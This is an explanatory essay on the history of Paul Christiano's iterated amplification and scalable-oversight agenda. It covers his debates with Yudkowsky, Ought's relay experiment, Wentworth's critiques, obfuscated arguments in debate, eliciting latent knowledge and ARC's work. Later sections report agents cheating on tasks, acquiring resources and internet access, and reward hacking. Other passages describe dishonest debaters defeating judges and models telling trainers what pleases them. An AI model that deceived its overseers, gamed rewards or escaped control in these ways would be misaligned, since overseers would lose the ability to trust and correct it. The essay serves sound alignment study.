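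Developers would then need an extremely powerful system before they could take the first step towards aligning one. They would have to isolate it, and could not even let it choose which questions to ask people, in case it used the questions to influence them. If they knew how to make such a system imitate people faithfully, they would already have solved alignment, and Yudkowsky asked why they would not use that solution directly. They could settle for a weaker imitator, but the imitation might then not be intelligent, human or aligned. He expected that a very powerful AI would be needed even to imitate people with an IQ of 90 for one day, well enough that the imitations stayed aligned inside a strange bureaucracy.

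Christiano replied that a less intelligent imitation would still be aligned if it did no harmful optimization. He accepted that imitations might "mess up all over the place" and that amplification would have to compensate for their incompetence.

In a 2017 Facebook exchange, Yudkowsky suggested that any learner powerful enough to predict complicated human judgments would contain something as intelligent as a human, with goals of its own, just as evolution produced humans with their own goals. Christiano agreed that a sufficiently large black box would be fatal to people who had to deal with it unaided. But he argued that before developers try to build an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, they can build one with an IQ of 199. Training by gradient descent, which adjusts a network in small steps, should raise intelligence almost continuously, so developers would always have a trusted system nearly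 as smart as the one in training.

Buck Shlegeris, who also took part in the exchange, guessed Yudkowsky would respond that the learner would have to be powerful enough to contain dangerous optimizers before it could produce even a weak aligned agent, and that the AI systems of the time would be too weak to help much with amplification. Christiano challenged anyone who believed this to say exactly what those systems could not do. The first agent in his scheme was supposed to be a subhuman AI much like those that already existed, so researchers could test critics' predictions immediately.

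The imitation argument is strong against exact copying, which Christiano had already given up. It is weaker against a gradual process, but only if the AI stays aligned through the earliest rounds, since an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 can't help until someone has built one.

### The cost of a million predictors

In an earlier conversation, Christiano had suggested a way to get faithful predictions from AI systems that nobody could trust individually. Developers would train a million varied predictors, in the hope that at least one had no goal except to predict accurately. Wherever the predictors disagreed, the developers would check what a real person did and remove the predictors that were wrong.

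Running a million predictors in place of one makes the system a million times slower. Yudkowsky also estimated how many comparisons it would take to catch a dishonest predictor. He imagined a team that exchanges a quadrillion messages, where corrupting any one of a billion of them might do harm. To leave room for its false messages, a dishonest predictor would have to lower the probability it gave to honest ones by about one part in a million. Each comparison with a real person would therefore multiply its odds by 0.999999. The odds would fall to about 37% of their original value after a million comparisons, and to about 0.1% after seven million. Because a few dishonest predictors among a million could gain a thousandfold advantage through lucky guesses, he doubled the figure to 14 million comparisons. Each comparison takes one person a day, so 14 million would take about 38,000 years of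 human work. He thought it might even take another 14 million for each additional dishonest predictor.

Christiano's best guess was that a small, fixed number of comparisons per bad predictor would be enough. He saw this as a tricky mathematical problem, so it worried him less than the others. But he had largely abandoned the scheme by then, partly because he thought even a million predictors would be too few. He had offered it only as one possible way to train a reliable system, and had since become more hopeful about verification and transparency.

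Yudkowsky would have considered a scheme that ran 20 times slower than its competitors, while Christiano thought that even a tenfold slowdown was "almost totally doomed". The objection about speed therefore rules out the million predictors, but it doesn't show that the rest of the agenda is too slow. The actual slowdown was unknown because nobody had a robust training method to measure.

### What Yudkowsky wanted to see, and what the two agreed on

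Yudkowsky set out what he would have to believe before he took a practical interest in the method. He wrote D for the amount of imperfection that a scheme allows. A D-imitation copies a person with that much imperfection, and a DD-imitation copies a team of D-imitations with the same imperfection again. His conditions were:

- Developers can build AI able to learn both kinds of imitation before someone else's unaligned AI ends the world.
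- Both kinds reliably preserve the goodness of the people they copy.
- Together the imitations are intelligent enough to perform a "pivotal act", his term for an action that decisively changes the world's prospects of surviving AI, and the alignment of the parts controls what the whole does.
- Developers can either trust one powerful AI to imitate faithfully, or combine many untrustworthy ones into something they can trust. The combination must not presuppose a trusted judge, should need data from only about 100 trustworthy people, and should run perhaps 20 times slower than its rivals, not a million times slower.

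Yudkowsky thought the method currently offered no way to align a powerful AI for anyone who did not already have an aligned superintelligence. Christiano agreed that most of the difficulties were real, but could not see why Yudkowsky thought they were about as hard as solving alignment from scratch.

Despite this verdict, Yudkowsky recommended giving Christiano as much money as he said he could use, and wished Christiano could use more. He did not expect anyone in the field to have a workable scheme, and could not name a paper from his own institute, MIRI, that would align an AGI either. He considered even one idea that directly addressed one difficulty an unusual accomplishment, and thought trustworthy imitation might be such an idea. Christiano agreed that nobody claimed to have finished and that the main question was which directions were most promising.

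### A direct attack or agent foundations

MIRI's main alternative was agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised agents. It covers questions such as how an agent can trust a successor it designs, how it should reason about a world it is part of, and how it should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved.

Christiano argued that most of the core difficulties in his approach would also affect this alternative, because any method has to deal with hidden side effects, harmful optimization inside a learned system, and systems about as smart as the people overseeing them. He did not think that better decision theory would make these problems much easier, and he called work on it "procrastinating on the key difficulties". He expected agent foundations to make progress and to help a little. But he thought researchers had not yet worked on the problems directly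 for long enough to give up, and he found it more productive to work through philosophical questions as they arose within a concrete strategy.

Christiano thought agent foundations might solve the problems, instead of postponing them, only if developers avoided large-scale machine learning altogether. He considered this a very serious handicap. He did not think it was obvious which was more promising, trying to prove that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in computer science, or trying to beat Google to AGI without large-scale machine learning. In his experience, working on the problems directly had produced steady progress.

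Progress in AI since then supports Christiano's judgment about the handicap. Every leading system depends on large-scale machine learning, so a theory that applied only to other kinds of systems would have had little use. His argument about shared difficulties is less conclusive, because one agenda can have better tools than another for the same obstacle. Christiano needed to know which kinds of optimization are harmful, and a theory of agents might help answer that question.

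### The evidence from language models

Developers now train language models in two main stages, each relevant to a different part of the 2018 dispute. A model first learns to predict human text, which is a form of imitation, and is then trained with reinforcement learning to score well on tasks.

The imitation stage went better than Yudkowsky's argument suggested. Models trained to predict text could hold conversations, split questions into parts and check one another's answers while still much weaker than human experts at most work. Developers could have put them in Christiano's team without first having to control a superintelligence. But nobody has built an exact imitation of a person, so these models do not refute Yudkowsky's claim that exact imitation takes superhuman ability. Their writing often passed for human, and he had warned that this gives no protection against harmful properties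 people cannot detect.

Reinforcement learning brings back the training on X that exact imitation was meant to avoid. If developers reward a coding agent whenever its program passes a set of tests, they reward X and can only hope for "only X". In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that such training might lead agents to seek power and hide their tracks, and that recent incidents suggest the danger is no longer just theoretical. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes groups of agents that got loose inside OpenAI in 2026 and coordinated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access.

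Cheating on a task usually means that the test for the intended behavior was poor, which is not quite the problem Yudkowsky described. Acquiring resources comes closer, because it is an extra activity that nobody asked for. But people eventually discovered these activities, so the incidents provide little evidence about how often agents do things that nobody notices.

It is also unclear how much of the behaviour comes from the rewards. A model trained on human writing has learned from many stories about AI systems that escape, and might be acting one out. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation that works on aligning superintelligence, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he did not know how to distinguish cheating for reward from playing a role. If reward causes most of the behaviour, developers could make systems safer by relying more on imitation, but if the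 training text causes it, even the imitation stage needs the safeguards that Christiano wanted.

### The 2026 debate with Irving

Irving and Yudkowsky debated for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026, mainly about scalable oversight, in which AI systems help supervise AI as it grows stronger. Iterated amplification is an early proposal for doing this. The LessWrong user gustaf (2026) published a written record of the debate, *Transcript*. The two began by taking turns stating beliefs that the other might reject, and raised or lowered a hand to show how strongly they disagreed. Yudkowsky first claimed that "superalignment", the alignment of superintelligent AI, is beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

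Yet Irving told 80,000 Hours that no scalable oversight method now in use definitely works at scale, and that nobody can yet prove that one would, even in a simplified mathematical setting. He thinks AI development should already have slowed down. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, according to Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*.

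Irving says AI companies still depend on something like Christiano's induction. They try to give today's models good character so that these can help supervise slightly stronger ones, and so on. A perfectly aligned superintelligence could probably supervise its own earlier training, but developers have to start with weaker models, and Irving says nobody knows whether that works. He expects a sudden shift as models pass human level, because people will no longer understand what they are rewarding. This is a problem for Christiano's answer about IQ 199 and IQ 200, because even if intelligence rises smoothly, evidence collected below human level may stop being a good guide above it.

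Irving's distrust comes partly from his work at DeepMind on Sparrow, a chatbot trained to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it still avoided racist remarks when answering factual questions but readily wrote racist poems.

He also described experiments that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI, in which two people debated the answer to a physics problem before a judge who had not seen it. Barnes found several ways for the dishonest debater to win and was able to fix all but one. In the remaining one, the dishonest debater presented a long, complicated argument that was false somewhere, although neither debater knew where. The honest debater could only say that there was probably a mistake, and the dishonest one would demand to know where it was. Irving calls these obfuscated arguments and says there is still no good solution. Much as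 in Yudkowsky's bureaucracy, every step can look acceptable to the people checking it while the whole is wrong.

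## Tests with people, Wentworth's criticism and the revision of the agenda

The 2018 experiment on algorithms did not show whether people can split up real mental work. Ought studied this with volunteers, and one of its tests came from a suggestion by Buck Shlegeris, who thought Christiano's proposal would make a good game.

### The relay experiment

From September to November 2018, Ought had programmers work in relay on puzzles from the website Project Euler, which require both a mathematical idea and a working program. One of the simpler puzzles asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player received the problem, a shared document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes, a new player who had seen none of the earlier work took over the notes and code. The relay continued until someone computed the right answer. Ought estimated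 that one of its players working alone would need between 20 and 90 minutes per problem.

The 103 programmers who took part started 40 problems, solved four, and worked for 48 hours in total. These totals make the relay look worse than it was, because the average problem received only about seven turns, or 72 minutes, which might not have been enough for one person either. The longest chain is better evidence, since 41 players spent nearly seven hours in total on one problem and never solved it. A single line of their code contained a bug that nobody could find in ten minutes. On another problem, the players' answer was off by only 0.00000001.

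One participant later described opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and needing the whole turn to read it. The same participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a small job that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. On some problems, players spent their turns tidying the notes for the next player.

Ought concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient on such problems than the usual way of working. It had not run a rigorous comparison, and players might have improved with practice. Ought (2018) had described Relay as an exploratory, short-term project to see which strategies people invent when the software does not make them split questions into a tree. Unlike the people in HCH, Relay players had no helpers to question, and they all inherited one growing document.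 The experiment is therefore better evidence about very short working times than about delegation. Ought studied trees in 2019 with a different program, Mosaic, which showed each user only one subquestion.

EleutherAI, an open research group, tested splitting on a language model instead of people. It gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, nested arithmetic expressions. With one level of nesting, GPT-3 was right 15% of the time when it answered directly and 66% when it worked step by step. With two levels, accuracy rose from 4% to 39%, and with three levels from 2% to 17%. Five in six of the step-by-step answers at three levels were still wrong, because one wrong step makes the final answer wrong. Current models make far fewer mistakes per step, so these percentages are only of historical interest. Arithmetic is also easy to split because the brackets already mark the pieces, whereas Relay players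 had to find them themselves.

### Wentworth's evidence from companies

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thought the outcome was obvious in advance. In 2022 he published what he called an uncharitable rant, warning that it was harsher than his considered opinion. He had heard about the relay from a participant, who said that the notes were mostly useless and that eventually one person would ignore them and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth remembered the turns as lasting about five minutes. He left out the cases in Ought's write-up where players quickly built on one another's work and reached the right answer.

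Wentworth's main evidence came from ordinary companies. He argued that anyone who has done mental work at a firm with more than a dozen people has seen that people divide such work badly. In his view, most bureaucrats are decent and want to help, but coordination and good interfaces between people's work are scarce. For example, when a business owner hires a lawyer to write a contract, the owner knows what it should achieve and the lawyer knows the law, but he expected an owner who was also an expert in contract law to write a much better one than the two of them together. He had seen the same problem with product designers and engineers. Businesses have had strong financial reasons to solve it but have found no general solution.

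A reader who had designed hardware in teams of about ten people said the members had to explain things to each other constantly, until their understanding of the task largely overlapped. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser was to change the algorithm, and only someone who understood both could see that. The reader thought replacing the ten people with a hundred, each working a tenth as long, would make the project collapse.

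Another reader pointed out that successful companies hire more people as they grow, which would make no sense if the work could not be divided. Wentworth replied that a hundred people get more done than one because they put in a hundred times the hours. Christiano's method requires more, because nobody on the team may do a large share of the thinking. Assembly lines show that some problems split well, but what matters is whether solving alignment involves even one subproblem that people cannot split without missing something crucial.

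That is a fair description of what the full method requires, and it matches Christiano's idea of an obstruction, a skill that no chain of amplified policies can reach. But the contract example is weaker than it looks, because the lawyer and the owner together surely write a better contract than either would alone, and a single round of amplification requires only that. The example counts against the method only if such gains stop early.

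### Safe parts and persuasive messages

Wentworth's other 2022 post concerned safety more than ability. He wrote that he understands transistors and knows how to wire them into a processor, write a compiler for it and train a neural network on it, but still does not know what goes on inside the trained network. So a person can understand every part and every connection without understanding the whole. Harmless parts can also make a harmful system, since an AI may have goals even though its transistors have none. Someone could watch each logic gate while a malicious program runs and never see a gate do anything wrong.

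Yudkowsky's "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" made much the same point, but Wentworth added an exception. If the agents are capable enough to model the whole organisation, each can work out which of its own actions will make the organisation behave well, and aligned agents will choose those actions. The exception does not cover HCH, because people with little time and a small piece of the problem cannot model the whole organisation.

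One commenter answered that the other side believes engineers can choose to combine understandable parts in an understandable way, and often do, not that safe parts *always* make a safe whole. The commenter thought the real danger was that equally powerful systems nobody understands may be much easier to build. Wentworth had called combining the parts an open research problem and the commenter called it an engineering problem, so they disagreed mainly about how hard it is. Another commenter suggested that optimists about HCH trust natural language as the interface between its members. Wentworth said this had never occurred to him because language loses so much. For example, clients regularly fail to tell sellers what they want.

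He also described how HCH might fail even if everyone in it is honest and trying to help. Someone far down the tree ignores the assigned subquestion, replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know X, and gives an argument. The person one level up finds this convincing and passes it on. The more persuasive the message is, the farther it travels, whether or not it is true. If everyone asks two subquestions, there are about a million people twenty levels down. If one in 10,000 of them sends such a message, about a hundred messages start up the tree, and anyone who receives two passes on the more persuasive one. A bigger tree produces more of these messages, so whatever reaches the top has survived stronger selection for persuasiveness.

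Requiring every answer to address its question would stop the crudest messages, but not a relevant but slanted answer. Christiano's security amplification, which keeps each message too small to contain an attack, was meant to address a similar danger, but it takes away some of the team's skills. When a commenter asked whether it would help if the people in the tree could run laboratory experiments, Wentworth said he would be a lot more optimistic, because experiments would let them judge claims by something other than whether the claims convince people.

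### The replies of Shah and Dai

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, had predicted the relay result in writing before anyone played. The example was a puzzle about the digits of cube numbers that Shlegeris expected to take him five hours. Shah guessed that a relay would need more than 50 times as long, or over 250 hours of work and 1,500 turns. He thought that on a 45-minute problem, the fifth player might well ignore the first four and work out the answer alone. He would have been much more hopeful about turns of 30 minutes. Shah was optimistic about the method but still expected the relay to fail, so its failure was consistent with both his view and Wentworth's.

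Shah thought that AI teams would differ from human bureaucracies in several ways:

- Office workers often do not share the goals of their organisation. Copies of one model, trained to do the task, would have less reason for politics.
- One model fills every position, so developers pay only once to work out a sophisticated way of cooperating. A company has to teach its methods to each employee.
- A hundred rounds of training with two subquestions each would approximate a team of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, which could use strategies that no human organisation can try.

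Wentworth accepted the point about a shared way of cooperating, but said that if the method depends on it, it should be central to the proposals and researchers should be testing it on people now. He rejected the point about size because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. On politics, he answered that an AI trained to imitate people would also imitate their habits, and that selection among messages can happen without bad intentions. Shah granted that this selection could become a major problem, but knew of no good real-world evidence that it makes teams useless.

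Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about alignment, drew on the economics of firms. Economists attribute most inefficiency in organisations to the conflicting interests of the people in them. Without that assumption, it is hard to explain with their models why large hierarchical firms exist at all. The members of HCH share one interest, so Dai asked why the usual problems of organisations should apply to them. Wentworth had drawn the opposite lesson from the same literature. He said that prices align incentives, but that people also learn from them what a resource is worth elsewhere, which they would need to know even if they all wanted the same thing.

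A third commenter supported Wentworth with a story from a shared house during the Covid pandemic. The residents had spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. Then they agreed that anyone could do anything, as long as they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection they brought home. The negotiations mostly stopped. The residents all trusted one another to report honestly, so their problem had been a lack of information.

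Dai was not persuaded that this carries over to HCH, which in theory has unlimited free labour for gathering information. Wentworth replied that coordination was still a problem at startups of about 20 people where he had worked, even though everybody seemed to want the same thing. That is some evidence against Dai, but it comes from one person's memory of firms whose staff were neither identical nor unlimited in number. Dai was sceptical of HCH for other reasons, and claimed only that Wentworth was too confident.

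### Why Christiano revised the agenda

In 2019 Wentworth asked Christiano what he would do when Ought's experiments failed, and Christiano answered that he would go back to more foundational research. By 2022 he had done so, and Wentworth took this as a case of experiments correcting a bad idea. Christiano gave different reasons. In a November 2021 comment on the sequence's preface, he still called iterated amplification a plausible way to train superhuman systems, but he now saw limits on what it could produce because of two theoretical problems.

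He had described one of them in 2020 as the problem of inaccessible information. Suppose an AI learns to predict what Alice will say next. Its trainers can check the predictions against what she says. To predict well, the AI probably has to represent what she is thinking, but nobody can check a report about that. Christiano called information accessible if people can check it, or if a model trained on checkable questions will also answer the uncheckable ones correctly, and inaccessible otherwise.

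Training a model to give plausible, consistent reports about Alice's thoughts does not solve the problem. The model could learn to translate its knowledge into words, which requires new machinery. Or it could learn to predict which answer will most please its trainers, which may be simpler and would pass every check at least as well.

This matters for competition between AI systems. Christiano imagined a company that tests every decision against easily measured quantities. Its code would become impossible to maintain, and it would lose customers' goodwill and get into trouble with regulators. People who could ask their AI only about accessible facts would run their affairs in the same way, while an AI with an easily measured goal could use everything it knew. People need access to one particular quantity to make AI serve human flourishing, but an AI can be dangerous if *any* ambitious goal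 is accessible.

Christiano described this as a concrete case of the obstructions he had discussed under capability amplification. He did not find it very plausible that amplification or debate could be a complete solution that works at any scale. But he called amplification by far the best concrete strategy available to scale up, and he knew of no other approach that made progress on inaccessible knowledge.

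The other problem was obfuscated arguments, which appeared in OpenAI's debate experiments and contain an error that neither debater can find. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this in *Debate update* with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is known to be a product of smaller primes, although nobody has found them. The dishonest debater claims it has no prime factors, picks some number X, and argues that there are none below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but could only reliably say which by factoring the number. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the honest proof must contain a mistake somewhere. Any step the judge checks is correct if it comes from the honest argument and *almost* always correct if it comes from the dishonest one.

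People can build such arguments in ordinary language too. The dishonest debater argues for a claim that would support the desired answer and that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then repeats this with other claims. After enough repetitions, the argument rests on many substantial false claims, and the debater doesn't need to know which ones are false. Barnes and colleagues built such arguments for every physics question they were studying. The honest arguments were also hard to check. Two of them had around 30 steps when less than half of each was written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to favour the honest side.

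Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust a large argument only if random checks would find a flaw. If an argument has a million steps and a single fatal error, checking a thousand steps finds it one time in a thousand. They had hoped that debate or amplification could verify arguments too large for anyone to go through, as long as a person could understand each step. Earlier mathematical results supported this but assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. For realistic debaters, the arguments may have to stay small relative to the computation used in training. This is a more serious problem for the 2018 scheme than the relay results, because better notes and more practice would not fix it.

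### Imitative generalization and latent knowledge

Amplification had relied on step-by-step reasoning. Christiano's next proposal instead tried to give the overseer what the model had learned from data. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, explains it with photographs of dogs. In the labelled photographs every husky stands on snow, but in the unlabelled ones some stand on grass. A network trained on the labelled photographs may learn that white pixels in the lower half mean "husky". This rule fits the training data perfectly but fails for huskies on grass. A person would find it much less believable than a description of a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf.

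The proposal is to search for written instructions, z, instead of training the network to label directly. If x₁, x₂, … are the labelled photographs and y₁, y₂, … their labels, the best instructions are those that maximise

log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

Here P(z) is how plausible a person finds the instructions, and P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is how likely that person thinks the label is after reading them. Models trained to imitate human judgments estimate both, since no person could judge every candidate. People then use the highest-scoring instructions to label the new photographs, and a final model learns from their labels. Its answers should approximate those people would give if they had studied all the data themselves.

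Written instructions may be a poor way to record what a network knows. A full account of how to recognise images would be enormously long, and it is unclear how anyone would write useful instructions for predicting how proteins fold. Barnes suggests letting z be a network whose parts carry explanatory labels, but then people have to judge whether the labels are true. She also suggests using amplification or debate to help people use a z too long to read, so the new proposal kept amplification as a component. She calls the new proposal "more of a research proposal than an algorithm".

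Christiano considered imitative generalization largely continuous with iterated amplification, and thought HCH limited both in basically the same way. By late 2021 he was concentrating on the hardest cases for all such methods. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit he had founded that year, framed these cases as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report the information it has when nobody can check the answer.

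### Leike's reply

Jan Leike, who in 2023 became co-lead of a new OpenAI team for aligning superintelligence, did not understand why obfuscated arguments had changed so many people's minds. He saw no good reason to have ever expected amplification or debate to scale indefinitely. His team wanted AI that could do alignment research at roughly human level, and he did not expect the problem to hinder that goal for a while.

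Christiano agreed that there was little sign of a practical problem for modestly superhuman systems. He also wrote that splitting tasks had become a core part of the default alignment approach at all the leading labs, and that his main regret was trying it too early, with GPT-3. His account counts against Wentworth's description of the research as a dead end. But it supports a smaller claim than the sequence made, since a tool that helps supervise the next few models might not work for later ones.

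They differed more over what the overseer should judge. Christiano thought Leike seemed more willing to let AI systems act and then evaluate the results. Christiano preferred to evaluate proposed actions before anyone carries them out. His approach makes AI systems less competitive when the overseer cannot see why an action is good, but rewarding results gives the AI a reason to seize control of whatever measures them. In 2023 Christiano thought the risk of such a takeover would stay small in the near future, and that AI might do a great deal of research before the risk became serious.

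### ARC's programme and Christiano's view in 2026

ARC now works on predicting a model's behaviour from its internal structure. Winer (2026), writing for himself and not for ARC, describes the intended process in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. Researchers would detect structure as the model acquires it during training, use that structure to estimate how often the model will cause a catastrophe, and train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. They would not have to wait for a failure to appear in testing. If a model fails once in a billion uses, a million tests have only a 0.1% chance of including a failure.

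The work depends on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle, which holds that for any network design, some method can estimate average behaviour from the weights at least as well as running the network on samples. ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network, when the inputs are random numbers. Its accuracy is an average over possible weights, so it is not guaranteed for the weights that training produces. The programme still needs ways to handle learned structure and real-world inputs.

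It also needs what Winer calls "something to align to", a mathematically defined function that scores how good the model's outputs are, even if that function is slow to compute. In the 2018 scheme, the amplified overseer was supposed to supply those scores.

Winer addresses the difficulty Wentworth raised about parts and wholes. A single neuron cannot be deceptive, but examining a network one neuron at a time would not rule out deception, because deception lies in how the neurons interact. The pieces must therefore be simple and also unable to "conspire". ARC tries to ensure this by writing its estimates as sums of terms with no correlations that the estimator can detect. This condition is much stricter than the one Christiano placed on subquestions in 2018, and nobody has yet met it for a large language model.

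Christiano has meanwhile become far more worried about the near term. In September 2026, when he joined OpenAI's board, he put the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Two months later he told Patel that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%, and would be significantly higher if developers continued at full speed. He saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless they slowed down.

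He expects better grading of AI work to help for the next few generations of models, along with fixes for reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its trainers wanted. After that, he gives no single current approach better than even odds of working. Patel summarizes the remaining hope as AI systems working out a solution themselves while AI research is accelerating.
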